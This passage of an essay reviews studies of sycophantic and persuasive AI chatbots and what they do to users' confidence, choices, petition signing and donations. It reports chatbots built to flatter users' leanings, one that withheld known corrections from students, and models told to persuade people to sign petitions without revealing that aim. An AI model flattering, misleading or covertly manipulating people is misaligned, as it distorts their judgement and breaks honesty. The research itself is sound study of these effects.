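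Becoming surer is reasonable if two people have reached nearly the same figure independently, but in these experiments the advice wasn't independent. In the first one, the researchers told participants that it came from an earlier participant, "Christine" or "Christian", who had ranked 7th out of 100, but a computer had calculated it from each person's own estimate. Someone who guessed 1,000 kilometres when the true distance was 2,000 could have received 950 or 1,050 as expert advice. The researchers had unintentionally built a sycophantic adviser, and participants gained confidence from advice that nearly repeated their own estimates. The participants made the same mistake as the user in Batista and Griffiths's Bayesian model, who assumes that the chatbot's examples are a fair sample.

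Schultze and colleagues also describe a 2009 study by Yaniv and two co-authors that comes even closer to sycophancy. Participants saw three estimates by other people, either drawn at random or picked for being close to the participant's own. Picking estimates for agreement made them less informative, yet participants were much more likely to keep their first answer after seeing these than after seeing random ones. The study's title includes the question of why people might be "more confident in their less accurate judgments".

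### What the extra confidence could lead to

A rise in confidence might change what someone does next by leading them to stop asking other people for advice. *Seeking advice* describes an experiment in which people could look at as many other people's estimates as they liked. Its hypothesis is that they look at more when the advice is far from their own estimate than when it is close. The woman might similarly feel no need to ask her mother after a chatbot has agreed with her. This would fit Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that a sycophantic chatbot left people feeling they had talked enough.

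She might also stake more on her view. Under the Kelly criterion, a standard rule for betting, someone with a probability p of winning an even-money bet should stake a share 2p − 1 of her money. She would stake 20% if she were 60% sure and 60% if she were 80% sure, so she would bet on the same side but have three times as much to lose. The equivalent in a quarrel might be telling the whole family that her sister is in the wrong, which would be harder to undo than staying silent.

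Finally, she might be harder to persuade later. Suppose her mother then raises a point that divides her odds of being right by three. If she was 60% sure, she drops to 33% and changes her mind. If the chatbot had already raised her confidence to 85%, she drops only to 65% and still thinks she was right. She needn't be stubborn for this to happen. Schultze and colleagues measured confidence but none of these consequences, so it remains an inference that the added confidence changes behaviour.

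### Advice from machines

Earlier research found that people's willingness to rely on algorithmic advice depended on the subject. Leib and colleagues cite evidence, including a 2019 study by Logg and co-authors, that people readily rely on AI for objective tasks such as numerical estimates. They also cite studies in which people were reluctant to use it for ethical decisions. People still express this reluctance about language models. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that participants in four preregistered studies, over 2,600 people in total, trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones.

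Lower trust in AI does not seem to reduce the influence of its advice much. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries trusted AI advisers less but still tended to shift their moral judgements towards the AI's advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) showed 189 people GPT-4o's advice on everyday dilemmas, but some believed a philosopher had written it. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, but the advice affected their judgements about equally whichever of the two they thought had written it.

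In a second study, Landes and colleagues had 490 people try out a chatbot that gave either useful answers or useless ones. One useless answer recommended daily interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. People rated the useless chatbot far lower, but when it later gave sensible advice on a dilemma, they followed it about as much as they followed the useful one. People may therefore judge a chatbot's answers one at a time. Yaniv and Kleinberger, by contrast, found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

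The third study tested whether the reasons given for advice mattered. Each of 663 participants judged a dilemma on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one), before and after a chatbot recommended the selfish option. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds they could get $300 online. The chatbot gave plausible reasons, no reasons, or absurd ones, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated. With no reasons, judgements moved about 7 points towards the advice. With plausible reasons, the published averages imply a shift of about 10 points. The difference was not statistically significant, but plausible reasons may have had a small effect. With absurd reasons, judgements moved about 7 points away from the advice, which the researchers had not predicted.

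*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as evidence that people adopt badly justified moral advice less often. That slightly overstates the result, because participants only moved a slider and did not adopt any advice. *Justification optional* (Krügel and colleagues, 2026) also found, with 1,269 people, that reasoned advice was no more acceptable than unreasoned advice, whether the advice was attributed to a chatbot or to a human moral adviser.

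Landes and colleagues suggest that people follow advice if it "seems good enough" and contains no obvious warning signs. If so, people are unlikely to notice when advice is sycophantic, because such advice is usually fluent, rarely absurd, and reaches a conclusion they already find plausible. It is less clear whether the reasons in such advice make it more influential. In the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme than disagreeable chatbots did, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Reasons may do more to strengthen an opinion than to change one, but the studies differ in too many ways to settle this.

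The laptop study also shows that people can keep much of their initial leaning after receiving advice against it. Averaged across the groups that received plausible reasons or none, participants' answers moved from 25 to 17, both on the altruistic side. In the second study, altruistic advice changed people's answers less than selfish advice did, probably because most people already leaned towards the altruistic option and had less room to move further.

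### What this predicts for sycophantic advice

These findings suggest that sycophantic advice rarely changes which option people favour but makes them more committed to it. This could still affect behaviour by keeping some people from changing their minds. Suppose 100 women lean towards ringing their sisters and 100 lean against it, and 20 in each group would switch sides if left alone. Then 80 of the first group ring and 20 of the second. If an agreeable chatbot halves the switching, 90 of the first group ring and 10 of the second. A researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that the chatbot had no effect, because there are 100 calls either way, but the difference between the groups has grown from 60 percentage points to 80.

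The prediction is less certain for people who are torn between what they want and what they think is right. Leib and colleagues had participants roll a die in private and report the number, and paid them more for higher numbers. Advice to lie made people lie more, but advice to be honest didn't make them more honest. The advice had the same effect whether a person or GPT-J, an early language model, wrote it. The researchers suggest that advice to break a rule can let people do so without thinking worse of themselves. Someone who feels she ought to ring but would rather not might be in a similar position, and an agreeable reply could change what she does as well as how sure she is.

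Most of the evidence for the prediction also comes from questions about distances, dates and calories, which don't concern anyone's behaviour, and from advisers who can't reply. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues reviewed 143 studies in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* and found two separate traditions, laboratory experiments and observational research in organisations. Neither is much like asking a chatbot for advice about a sister. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, which used real money, is a more direct test of the prediction.

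## Choices made straight after talking to an agreeable chatbot

In a March 2026 experiment with about 1,500 American adults, Conlon and Schwardmann found that people's choices moved closer together after they talked to an ordinary chatbot, even though the chatbot sided with its users. If agreeable advice made people more committed to what they already favoured, those who started out leaning in opposite directions should have ended up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann preregistered the experiment and released the results as a working paper.

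### One decision from start to finish

Each participant made ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of 30. Conlon and Schwardmann took the set from an earlier study by other economists, so they could not pick tasks that suited a particular conclusion. Participants might have to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, estimate a tax bill, or decide how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser. In 24 of the tasks, money depended on the answer. At the end, the researchers picked one of each person's tasks at random and carried out the decision.

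One task is the $3 gift to a stranger described earlier, which economists call the dictator game. Participants answer two questions that check whether they understand the rules, then say whether they are leaning towards sending "a substantial amount" or "little or nothing". They are then randomly assigned to decide straight away or to talk first to either an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one.

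The conversation lasted between two and a half and four minutes. It opened with a ready-made message that described the task and stated the participant's leaning. Participants could edit this message, but they sent about 86% of the messages unchanged. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, with instructions to be friendly and brief. The more sycophantic one was also instructed to help users feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. After the chat, participants chose an amount and rated how certain they were that it was the best one for them.

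Some invented figures show how the researchers calculate polarisation in this game.

| Average amount sent | People leaning towards a lot | People leaning towards little | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | $1.80 | $0.60 | $1.20 |
| After a chat | $1.70 | $0.70 | $1.00 |

The gap is the polarisation of choices, and the effect of the chatbot is the change in that gap:

change in polarisation = (1.70 − 1.80) − (0.70 − 0.60) = −0.20

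The last step is to divide by the standard deviation of the amounts people send without a chat, so that the researchers can average across tasks measured in dollars, hours or percentages. If that standard deviation were $1, the chatbot would have reduced polarisation by 0.20 standard deviations. A positive result would mean the chatbot had pushed people apart.

### The chatbot took sides and choices converged

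To measure sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 arguments that could come up in the tasks. In the dictator game, for example, one argument for sending more is that the researchers double the gift, and one for sending less is that it might get lost. A judge model then marked which arguments the chatbot raised in each conversation.

The researchers report that the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument favoured the user's leaning, and the more sycophantic one 59 points more likely. These figures are about twice the difference for any single argument. In their regression table, the ordinary chatbot raised a typical argument for the higher option with 41% of the users who leaned towards that option and 27% of those who leaned the other way, a gap of 14 points. The gap for arguments on the opposite side was about 15 points, and the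 published 29 is the sum of the two. The share of arguments that supported the user is easier to interpret and appears in the table with the main results.

| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Effect on people leaning towards the higher option | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Effect on people leaning towards the lower option | +0.10 | +0.02 |
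| Change in polarisation | −0.22 | −0.03 |

The last three rows are in standard deviations and compare each chatbot with no chat. Without a chat, the two groups' choices differed by about 1.03 standard deviations, so the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by roughly a fifth. The more sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect (p = 0.34). Its 95% confidence interval is about −0.10 to +0.04, so a sizeable average polarising effect is unlikely.

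The difference between the two chatbots was highly significant, so sycophancy did influence participants. It moved them towards their initial leaning, but only enough to cancel the pull in the other direction. This agrees with the finding by Cheng and colleagues that people were less willing to make amends after talking to an affirming chatbot than after talking to a disapproving one, although that experiment had no group without a chatbot.

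The 0.22 figure probably overstates how far opinions moved. Three of the 30 tasks offered only two options, such as cooperating with a partner or betraying them. Someone who leans towards cooperating and then cooperates can't become any more cooperative, so any change a chat causes in these tasks must reduce polarisation. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in those three tasks with ratings of certainty, the average effect fell to about 0.14, which was still clearly different from zero.

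### What the experts expected

The researchers also asked 249 specialists, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, to predict the result. The researchers told them that the chatbot was similar to ChatGPT and briefly described every task. Most respondents (84.7%) correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic. When asked how a sycophantic chatbot would affect choices, 82.3% predicted that it would polarise them, and only 10% expected choices to converge as much as they did.

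Even the experts who predicted the right direction mostly had a different reason for it. About one expert in ten thought sycophancy would backfire, with a more flattering chatbot pushing users further away from their leaning. Only six of the 249 experts predicted both that the ordinary chatbot would make users' choices more alike and that sycophancy would work against this.

### Which decisions moved

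The ordinary chatbot brought choices closer together in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the effect was significant at the 10% level in ten of them. It appeared to polarise choices in one task, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee (p = 0.054). Across 30 tasks, chance alone should produce one or two results at that level in each direction, so the coffee result is weak evidence of polarisation. The ten tasks in which choices moved significantly closer together are far more than chance would explain.

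In the eight tasks that Conlon and Schwardmann classed as moral, the change was −0.07, with a confidence interval from about −0.21 to +0.07, so these tasks alone don't show that the chatbot made people's choices converge. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between the moral tasks and the rest, and they conclude that choices converged in both. The moral tasks are also the most like the quarrel between the sisters, because they set a person's own interests against somebody else's.

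In these eight tasks, encouraging people's existing leanings seems to have made generous people more generous without making the others more selfish. The higher option is the more generous or cooperative one in most of the tasks. The more sycophantic chatbot raised the answers of people already leaning towards the higher option by 0.14 standard deviations. Answers from people leaning towards the lower option also rose, by 0.06, but that rise was not significant. The researchers did not set out to test this, and one of the tasks had confusingly worded options, so the finding needs checking in a new experiment.

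The effect also depended on the model. When instructed to build users' confidence, GPT-4o still reduced polarisation by about 0.1, while GPT-5.2 increased it slightly, though the increase was not statistically significant. Without that instruction, GPT-5.2 reduced polarisation at least as much as GPT-4o did. The newer model may simply have been better at following whatever instructions it was given. If so, the average result for the more sycophantic chatbot makes a current model with the same instruction look slightly safer than it would be.

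### Whether information outweighed flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that an agreeable chatbot still tells people things they had overlooked, and that this usually matters more than the flattery. One of the tasks shows how it could happen. The participant has to guess which of two bags a marble came from. The Red Bag is 60% red marbles and the Blue Bag 40%, and the marble is red, so many people would lean towards the Red Bag. But the instructions also say that the Blue Bag was twice as likely to be the one in use. Taking both facts into account, the probability of the Red Bag is:

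(1/3 × 0.6) ÷ (1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.4) ≈ 43%

Suppose a chatbot agrees that a red marble points to the Red Bag, praises the user's reasoning and then mentions that the Blue Bag was more likely to begin with. Two of the three remarks are agreeable, but the user already knew the marble's colour and learns only from the third. The same could happen to the woman who cancelled her sister's dinner. She knows how tired she was, so hearing it again adds little, and a passing remark that her sister had cooked for six might affect her more than several sentences of sympathy.

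The paper reproduces a conversation that fits this account. The participants were playing a game in which three people each hold $3 and can pay into a shared fund, which grows by a fifth before they split it equally. One participant told the ordinary chatbot that she was leaning towards contributing little. It agreed that holding back was tempting, and worked out that each dollar she put in would bring her back only 40 cents. But it pointed out that everyone would lose if they all held back, and suggested a moderate contribution as a compromise. She paid in $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning talked to the more sycophantic chatbot, which told them to trust their instincts, and paid in nothing. The researchers chose these conversations to illustrate how the effect might arise, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often it does.

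Better evidence comes from the seven tasks that had a correct answer, where people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary chatbot than after no chat. The chatbot also seems to have helped people more when they had more to learn. It reduced polarisation by 0.36 among people who had got one of the initial comprehension questions wrong and by 0.19 among the rest, although that difference could be due to chance.

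Across tasks and chatbots, a larger share of supporting arguments went with less convergence. That share predicted choices better than ratings of how much the chatbot agreed with users or flattered them, and flattery was the weakest predictor. This matches the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, where the effect on opinions also depended on the facts a chatbot supplied.

The researchers suggest two more reasons why information might influence people more than flattery does. A little flattery can make people more receptive to an opposing point, and users may have learned to discount a chatbot's praise, as employers discount references that are always glowing. The data don't support the second idea. People who named sycophancy or flattery as a drawback of AI should discount the praise most, but the chatbot had about the same effect on them as on everyone else.

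### Other possible explanations

Conlon and Schwardmann considered several other reasons why choices might have converged. One is that flattery backfired, as some experts had predicted, because people resent it or grow suspicious when it is transparent. If so, the more sycophantic chatbot should have made choices converge more than the ordinary one did, but it had less effect.

A second possibility is that people who used both chatbots found the ordinary one critical by comparison. If so, the effect should have grown during the session, as more people encountered the sycophantic version. It was 0.18 in the first five tasks and 0.24 in the last five, but the difference was not significant.

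A third possible explanation is that the conversation merely made people answer more randomly, which would tend to move those near the end of a scale back towards the middle. But people's answers became more accurate, which randomness would not explain. Once the researchers excluded the two-option tasks, the effect was also not significantly related to how close people had been to the end of the scale.

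Thinking time is harder to rule out as an explanation. People who chatted spent about three minutes longer on the decision than people who didn't, and the extra thought alone might have moderated their views. The researchers correctly argue that the content of the conversation must matter, because the two chatbots took up equal time and had different effects. But that doesn't show how much of the difference between the ordinary chatbot and no chat came from the chatbot. If thinking alone brought choices together by 0.2, the ordinary chatbot's arguments would have added almost nothing, and the more sycophantic chatbot's would have cancelled the benefit of thinking. The researchers also found no link between time spent and convergence across tasks, but chat length was limited, so time may have varied too little to reveal one. They could settle the question by asking another group to spend three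 minutes writing down their reasons without a chatbot.

The experiment also had no even-handed chatbot, but the two it did have allow a rough estimate of what one might do. Moving from 62% supporting arguments, the ordinary chatbot's average, to 77% weakened the reduction in polarisation by 0.18 standard deviations, or about 0.012 for each percentage point. If the same rate applied below 62%, a chatbot that gave equal numbers of arguments on both sides would reduce polarisation by about 0.36 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot's agreeableness would then make its effect around 40% smaller than that. The effect would reach zero at about 80% supporting arguments, and a chatbot beyond that point would start to polarise choices. Two averages can't establish that the relationship is a straight line, so these estimates suggest only that the ordinary chatbot may have reduced polarisation noticeably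 less than an even-handed one would.

### More certain without choosing differently

After choosing, participants rated how sure they were that the right answer was on one side of a cutoff, for example that the right amount to send was above $1.50. Compared with no chat, the more sycophantic chatbot did widen the gap in these ratings between people with opposite leanings, by 0.12 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot, if anything, narrowed it.

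People who talked to the more sycophantic chatbot made much the same choices as they would have made alone, but they were surer of the direction they had been leaning in. Research on advice-taking predicts roughly this result when advice repeats a person's own view. Participants made their choice and gave their rating straight after the conversation, so the results would not show any later effect of the added certainty, such as ignoring a friend's objection.

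Participants also rated how certain they were of their exact choice. In the 23 tasks without a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot raised this certainty by 0.12 standard deviations and the more sycophantic one by 0.19. Conlon and Schwardmann take the rise after the ordinary chatbot as a sign that people found it informative. The larger rise after the more sycophantic chatbot weakens that argument, because that chatbot gave a more one-sided set of arguments and did not improve accuracy any more than the ordinary one. Extra certainty can come from good information or from hearing one's own view repeated, as Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle also showed, so only the gain in accuracy favours Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation.

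### Whether people wanted more agreement

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a later task. The researchers acted on this choice for a random 1% of participants. People found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03) than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. Overall, about 65% wanted to keep the chatbot they had just used. The model mattered more than sycophancy, with GPT-5.2 over five percentage points more popular than GPT-4o.

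These differences are tiny, but they count against the idea that companies could win users over by making chatbots ever more agreeable. They seem to conflict with an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which people tried three chatbots and more than half preferred the sycophantic one to the neutral and challenging ones. Here, however, the alternative already took the user's side most of the time. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may be about as agreeable as people want. The topics also differed, and people may want support when discussing a friendship but mainly want help when estimating a tax bill.

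Participants' requests for AI help support the same conclusion. Before most tasks, they said whether they would rather talk to a chatbot about that task or a later one. They wanted help more often with complex tasks and those with a correct answer, and less often with moral ones. They did not favour the tasks in which the chatbot was most polarising.

### How far the result reaches

An obvious objection is that people have no emotional attachment to decisions about cola production or bags of marbles. Conlon and Schwardmann answer that social scientists have studied many of these decisions for decades because they capture something important, and that the experts predicted polarisation in these very tasks. The experts' mistaken prediction shows that the result was not obvious in advance, but it doesn't show that the tasks resemble the situations people worry about. The experts may have been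 just as wrong, in either direction, about how an agreeable chatbot affects a family quarrel.

The stakes were also low, at around $3 for most tasks, and only one decision in ten counted. With more to lose, people might look harder for counterarguments, or they might hold more firmly to the option they wanted. The experiment did not vary the stakes, so it can't show which.

Self-image is probably the more serious limitation. Participants were deciding what to do next, so they could change their minds without admitting a mistake, and they had formed their leanings only moments earlier. The woman who cancelled the dinner has held her view for three days, and giving it up would mean accepting that she had treated her sister badly. An argument that easily shifts a choice about $3 might not shift her, and she might be readier to accept reasons to keep her view. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge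 that sycophancy may polarise choices more closely tied to identity or ego, and they point to the experiments on politics and personal conflict as signs that it might.

Finally, each participant talked to the chatbots for about 20 minutes in a session of about an hour. People who use a chatbot every day might come to trust it more and check it less. The ordinary chatbot brought choices together more among people who used AI at least weekly (0.26) than among those who used it less (0.10). That is mildly reassuring, but people choose how much to use AI, and frequent users may differ in other ways, such as being better at getting useful answers from it.

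### When agreement made people perform worse

In another study, *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) found that agreeable assistance led to much worse results. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning, but were not experts, to repair two faulty machine-learning programs. One predicted whether a person had a high income and the other predicted the quality of wine. Each contained four planted mistakes, such as failing to allow for data in which one group was ten times as large as the other. Each student worked on one program with a highly sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one, in 10 to 15 minutes.

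The researchers scored the programs with a measure called F1, which is high only if a program finds most of the cases it is looking for and raises few false alarms. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement each student had achieved:

improvement = (student's score − starting score) ÷ (best score − starting score)

On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the highly sycophantic one, which was not significantly different from no improvement. Results varied so much that some students must have made the program worse.

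The students brought similar misconceptions to both chatbots and relied on both to a similar extent, but the chatbots responded differently. One student asked the sycophantic chatbot a question based on a mistaken idea, received code unrelated to the real problem, and then spent several rounds trying to make that code run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot", the student said afterwards. Correction did not always work. Another student was sure that a program did not have a particular fault, ignored the less sycophantic chatbot's correction, and later rated that chatbot unreliable because of it.

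Bo and colleagues also had the students rate 12 true or false statements about the programs from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). After using the less sycophantic chatbot, students were more confident in the true statements and less confident in the false ones. The sycophantic chatbot produced no significant improvement. The number of statements on which students leaned toward the correct answer did not differ significantly between the two chatbots, so here too the clearer effect was on confidence.

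Much of the contrast with Conlon and Schwardmann's result comes from what the sycophantic chatbot was compared with. Everyone in the study by Bo and colleagues worked with a chatbot, so the sycophantic one may have held students back, or it may only have failed to help, much like the more sycophantic chatbot in the experiment on choices.

The less sycophantic chatbot was unusually well informed. A separate language model, which had the list of planted mistakes, read each question, worked out what the student had misunderstood and told the chatbot. The less sycophantic chatbot usually corrected the misunderstanding, while the sycophantic one had instructions to go along with it. An ordinary chatbot would have had no such list, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the effect of sycophancy. They also encouraged students to begin with their own theory of what was wrong,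 because in pilot sessions the two chatbots behaved alike when people just asked what the problem was.

In both experiments, the outcome may have depended on whether the chatbot still told people what they had missed. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot devoted 38% of its arguments to the other side. Bo and colleagues built a chatbot that had information about the user's mistake but did not mention it. The importance of pointing out what people missed would also explain why Naveed and Fain found that agreeable feedback made no difference to the quality of people's emails, since a complaint to a neighbour rarely depends on correcting a particular misunderstanding.

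The students had some protection because they could check the program's score whenever they liked. They sensed that they had achieved less with the sycophantic chatbot, but they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, and 17 of the 24 did not notice that one was more sycophantic. Some blamed themselves for asking the wrong questions. People with personal problems have no score to check. If the woman's sister stays silent, for example, the woman may take the silence as further proof that her sister is being unreasonable.

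## Whether changing minds and changing behaviour go together

After talking to an agreeable chatbot, people often become more confident without choosing differently. Researchers studying persuasion, where the chatbot tries to win people over, can check whether a change of opinion brings a change in behaviour, but most have measured only opinions. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how far 19 language models could shift the political views of 76,977 people. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes studies in which about one in ten people in Canada and Poland changed how they said they would vote after talking to a partisan chatbot. David Rand, a senior author on the studies, warned that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes".

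In April 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues released results from two preregistered petition experiments that measured opinions and actions. They ran the experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both.

### Signatures and donations

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of eight real petitions, such as a call by the Electoral Reform Society for seats in parliament to match how people vote. Participants rated their support for the petition from 1 to 7, talked to an AI model for about seven minutes, and rated their support again. For about four in five participants, the model had instructions to persuade them to sign without revealing that intention. The rest, the control group, had a neutral conversation about a subject such as recycling or fluoride. Everyone could then sign the petition on its website with their name and email address.

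The table shows how much more people did after a persuasive conversation than after a neutral one.

| Action | First experiment (8,000 people) | Second experiment (9,950 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directed charity money to the petition's organisation | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Donated from their own bonus | +£0.08 | Not measured |
| Clicked a screen to raise money (up to 100 clicks) | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

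People responded most strongly when the action was easiest. They gave only 8p more from their own bonuses, which ranged from 50p to £4. The extra clicks came partly from one petition on child poverty, and without it the effect on clicks was no longer statistically significant.

The second experiment tested new persuasion strategies, but they explain only part of the rise from 12.8 to 19.7 points. Both experiments included instructions to give facts about the issue, which raised signing by about 12 points in the first and 16 in the second. The second experiment also used newer models and two different petitions.

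Opinions changed less than behaviour did. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations. Signing rose by 19.7 percentage points, which is at least 0.39 standard deviations, because a yes-or-no outcome can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. In the health experiments described earlier, behaviour changed only a third to two-thirds as much as intention. The comparison is loose, because supporting a cause is different from intending to sign a petition. Timing probably matters too, since the petition appeared as soon as the conversation ended and people had no time to forget it or put it off.

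Being asked to sign may also explain much of the increase. All the persuasive models had instructions to get a signature, whereas people in the control group had talked about something else before they saw the petition. The experiments show that a persuasive conversation works better than an unrelated one. They don't show how much the model's arguments added to the effect of being asked, because no group read the petition with only a plain request to sign it.

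### The most convincing conversations did not bring the most signatures

In the first experiment, the researchers combined five AI models with three kinds of persuasive instruction, making 15 conditions. They calculated each condition's effects on support for the petition and on signing it. If people sign because a conversation has changed their minds, the conditions that changed opinions most should also have produced the most signatures, but the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. In the second experiment, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

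The eight strategies included stirring up emotion, asking people to imagine regretting inaction, leading them through growing commitments, and helping them form an implementation intention. A combined strategy, which let the model choose among all the others, raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, followed by implementation intentions at 21.2 and growing commitments at 20.6. Giving facts about the issue raised signing the least, by 16.2 points, although it was among the best strategies for changing opinions. The strategies differed far more in their effect on opinions, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations.

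The first experiment also suggests that facts change opinions but have no advantage in getting people to act. Instructions to give facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200, but the two raised signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 points respectively). Across the 15 conditions, people's ratings of how much they had learned had a correlation of 0.87 with the effect on support and −0.15 with the effect on signing.

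### How much so few conditions can establish

A correlation across 15 conditions is very imprecise, even with thousands of participants, because each condition supplies only one data point. By the usual approximation, the first experiment's correlation of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.47 to 0.55, and the second's correlation of 0.18, across eight strategies, has one from −0.60 to 0.79. If the true correlation were 0.5, the first experiment would have had about a 50% chance of detecting it and the second about 25%. Pooling the two gives an estimate of about 0.09, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.51. These results make a strong correlation unlikely but are compatible with a moderate one.

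Chance differences between groups make a weak correlation even more likely. Each condition in the first experiment had just over 400 people, so its measured signing rate could easily be four percentage points too high or too low. If all 15 conditions were really about equally good at getting signatures, the correlation would be close to zero even if people signed only because they had changed their minds.

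The figures for learning are better evidence that opinion and action respond to different things. In the first experiment, the intervals around the two correlations, 0.87 (about 0.64 to 0.96) and −0.15 (about −0.61 to 0.39), don't overlap. But part of the 0.87 may come from the way people fill in questionnaires, since both learning and support are ratings. These correlations were exploratory in the first experiment, but the researchers preregistered them for the second and found much the same pattern.

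All these correlations compare conditions, not individuals. They show that a developer or campaigner who picked the chatbot that changed opinions most would not reliably get the one that produced the most signatures. A person whose support rose may still have been more likely to sign than one whose support stayed the same.

### Other comparisons of opinion and action

An earlier review, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021), reached a different conclusion. It drew on 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a persuasive message, and found that the relative effectiveness of the different versions was "strikingly similar" whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. This suggests that opinions are a reasonable guide to which message gets people to act.

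The two results may conflict less than they appear to. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) bases the conclusion in its title on a review of 1,149 studies. If most changes to a message have little effect on any outcome, their effects will look similar across all outcomes. Telling an AI model to give facts is an exception, because it changes opinions a good deal more than most other instructions do, which leaves more room for its effects on opinion and action to differ.

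*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) found a different mismatch between changes in people's minds and changes in their behaviour. It studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side of a question, while others read one-sided information cards. The table compares the model with the cards.

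| Subject | Opinions | Action without payment | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed more | More people offered to sign a petition | No clear difference in donations |
| Finance | Changed more | No clear difference in requests to see an adviser | More people staked a bonus on their chosen investments |
| Health | Mixed results | No clear difference in requests to see an adviser | No clear difference in spending a bonus on a supplement |

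A model that changes people's opinions about a policy may therefore get them to offer a signature but not money. Akbulut and colleagues invented the charities, funds and supplements, and participants who offered to sign never reached a real petition, so these actions are further from everyday behaviour than the signatures in the British experiments. But their study used a more demanding comparison, because the control group read arguments on the same subject.

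### Opponents changed their minds and supporters signed

Hackenburg and colleagues also split participants into supporters, who had rated the petition above 5 out of 7 beforehand, and non-supporters. The conversations changed opinions mainly among non-supporters, but increased signing mainly among supporters. The analysis was exploratory, so the result needs confirming in a new experiment.

Supporters who already rate a petition 6 or 7 can't raise their rating much, but the researchers report that this ceiling does not explain the difference. They compare the difference to political science's distinction between persuasion, which changes people's minds, and mobilisation, which gets people who already agree to act. If some chatbots persuade and others mobilise, this could remove the correlation between opinion change and signing across conditions. Suppose one chatbot gives facts and moves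 many opponents from 2 to 3 on the scale, but they still don't want to sign. Another asks supporters to sign now, and many do, although their opinion stays at 6. The first chatbot changes opinions more, but the second gets more signatures.

The result doesn't require two separate psychological processes, however. Opponents are so unlikely to sign that the same influence can have little visible effect on them. Suppose a conversation multiplies everyone's odds of signing by 2.7. The share who sign would rise from 2% to about 5% among opponents, and from 30% to about 54% among supporters. That is an increase of 3 points for opponents and 24 for supporters, even though everyone's odds changed equally. Most of the extra signatures would still come from people who already agreed.

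### Raising money for Save the Children

The strongest evidence that AI can get people to give money comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026). The paper compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional fundraisers from AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The researchers paid the fundraisers £140 an hour and offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the most successful.

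Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Of the 2,888 people in the analysis, 1,528 talked to Claude about Save the Children, 1,019 talked to a fundraiser, and 341 had a neutral conversation with an AI. Each could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. On average, people gave 21.3p more after talking to Claude, and 6.6p more after talking to a fundraiser, than after the neutral conversation.

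The paper describes the AI as more than three times as effective, but this ratio is uncertain because the fundraisers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The difference of 14.7p between the AI and the fundraisers is more precise (95% interval 11.3p to 18.1p). Some of it came from the share of people who gave something, which was 6 percentage points higher with Claude. Those who gave also gave about 13p more on average.

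Claude was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve. Facts may therefore help prompt action when they are about the action itself rather than the problem it addresses. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't test a version of Claude without such facts.

The fundraisers were also at an unfamiliar disadvantage because they had to type and could not paste in prepared text. In another experiment in the same paper, an AI changed opinions more than champion debaters did, but not when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. They did not test the effect of these limits on donations.

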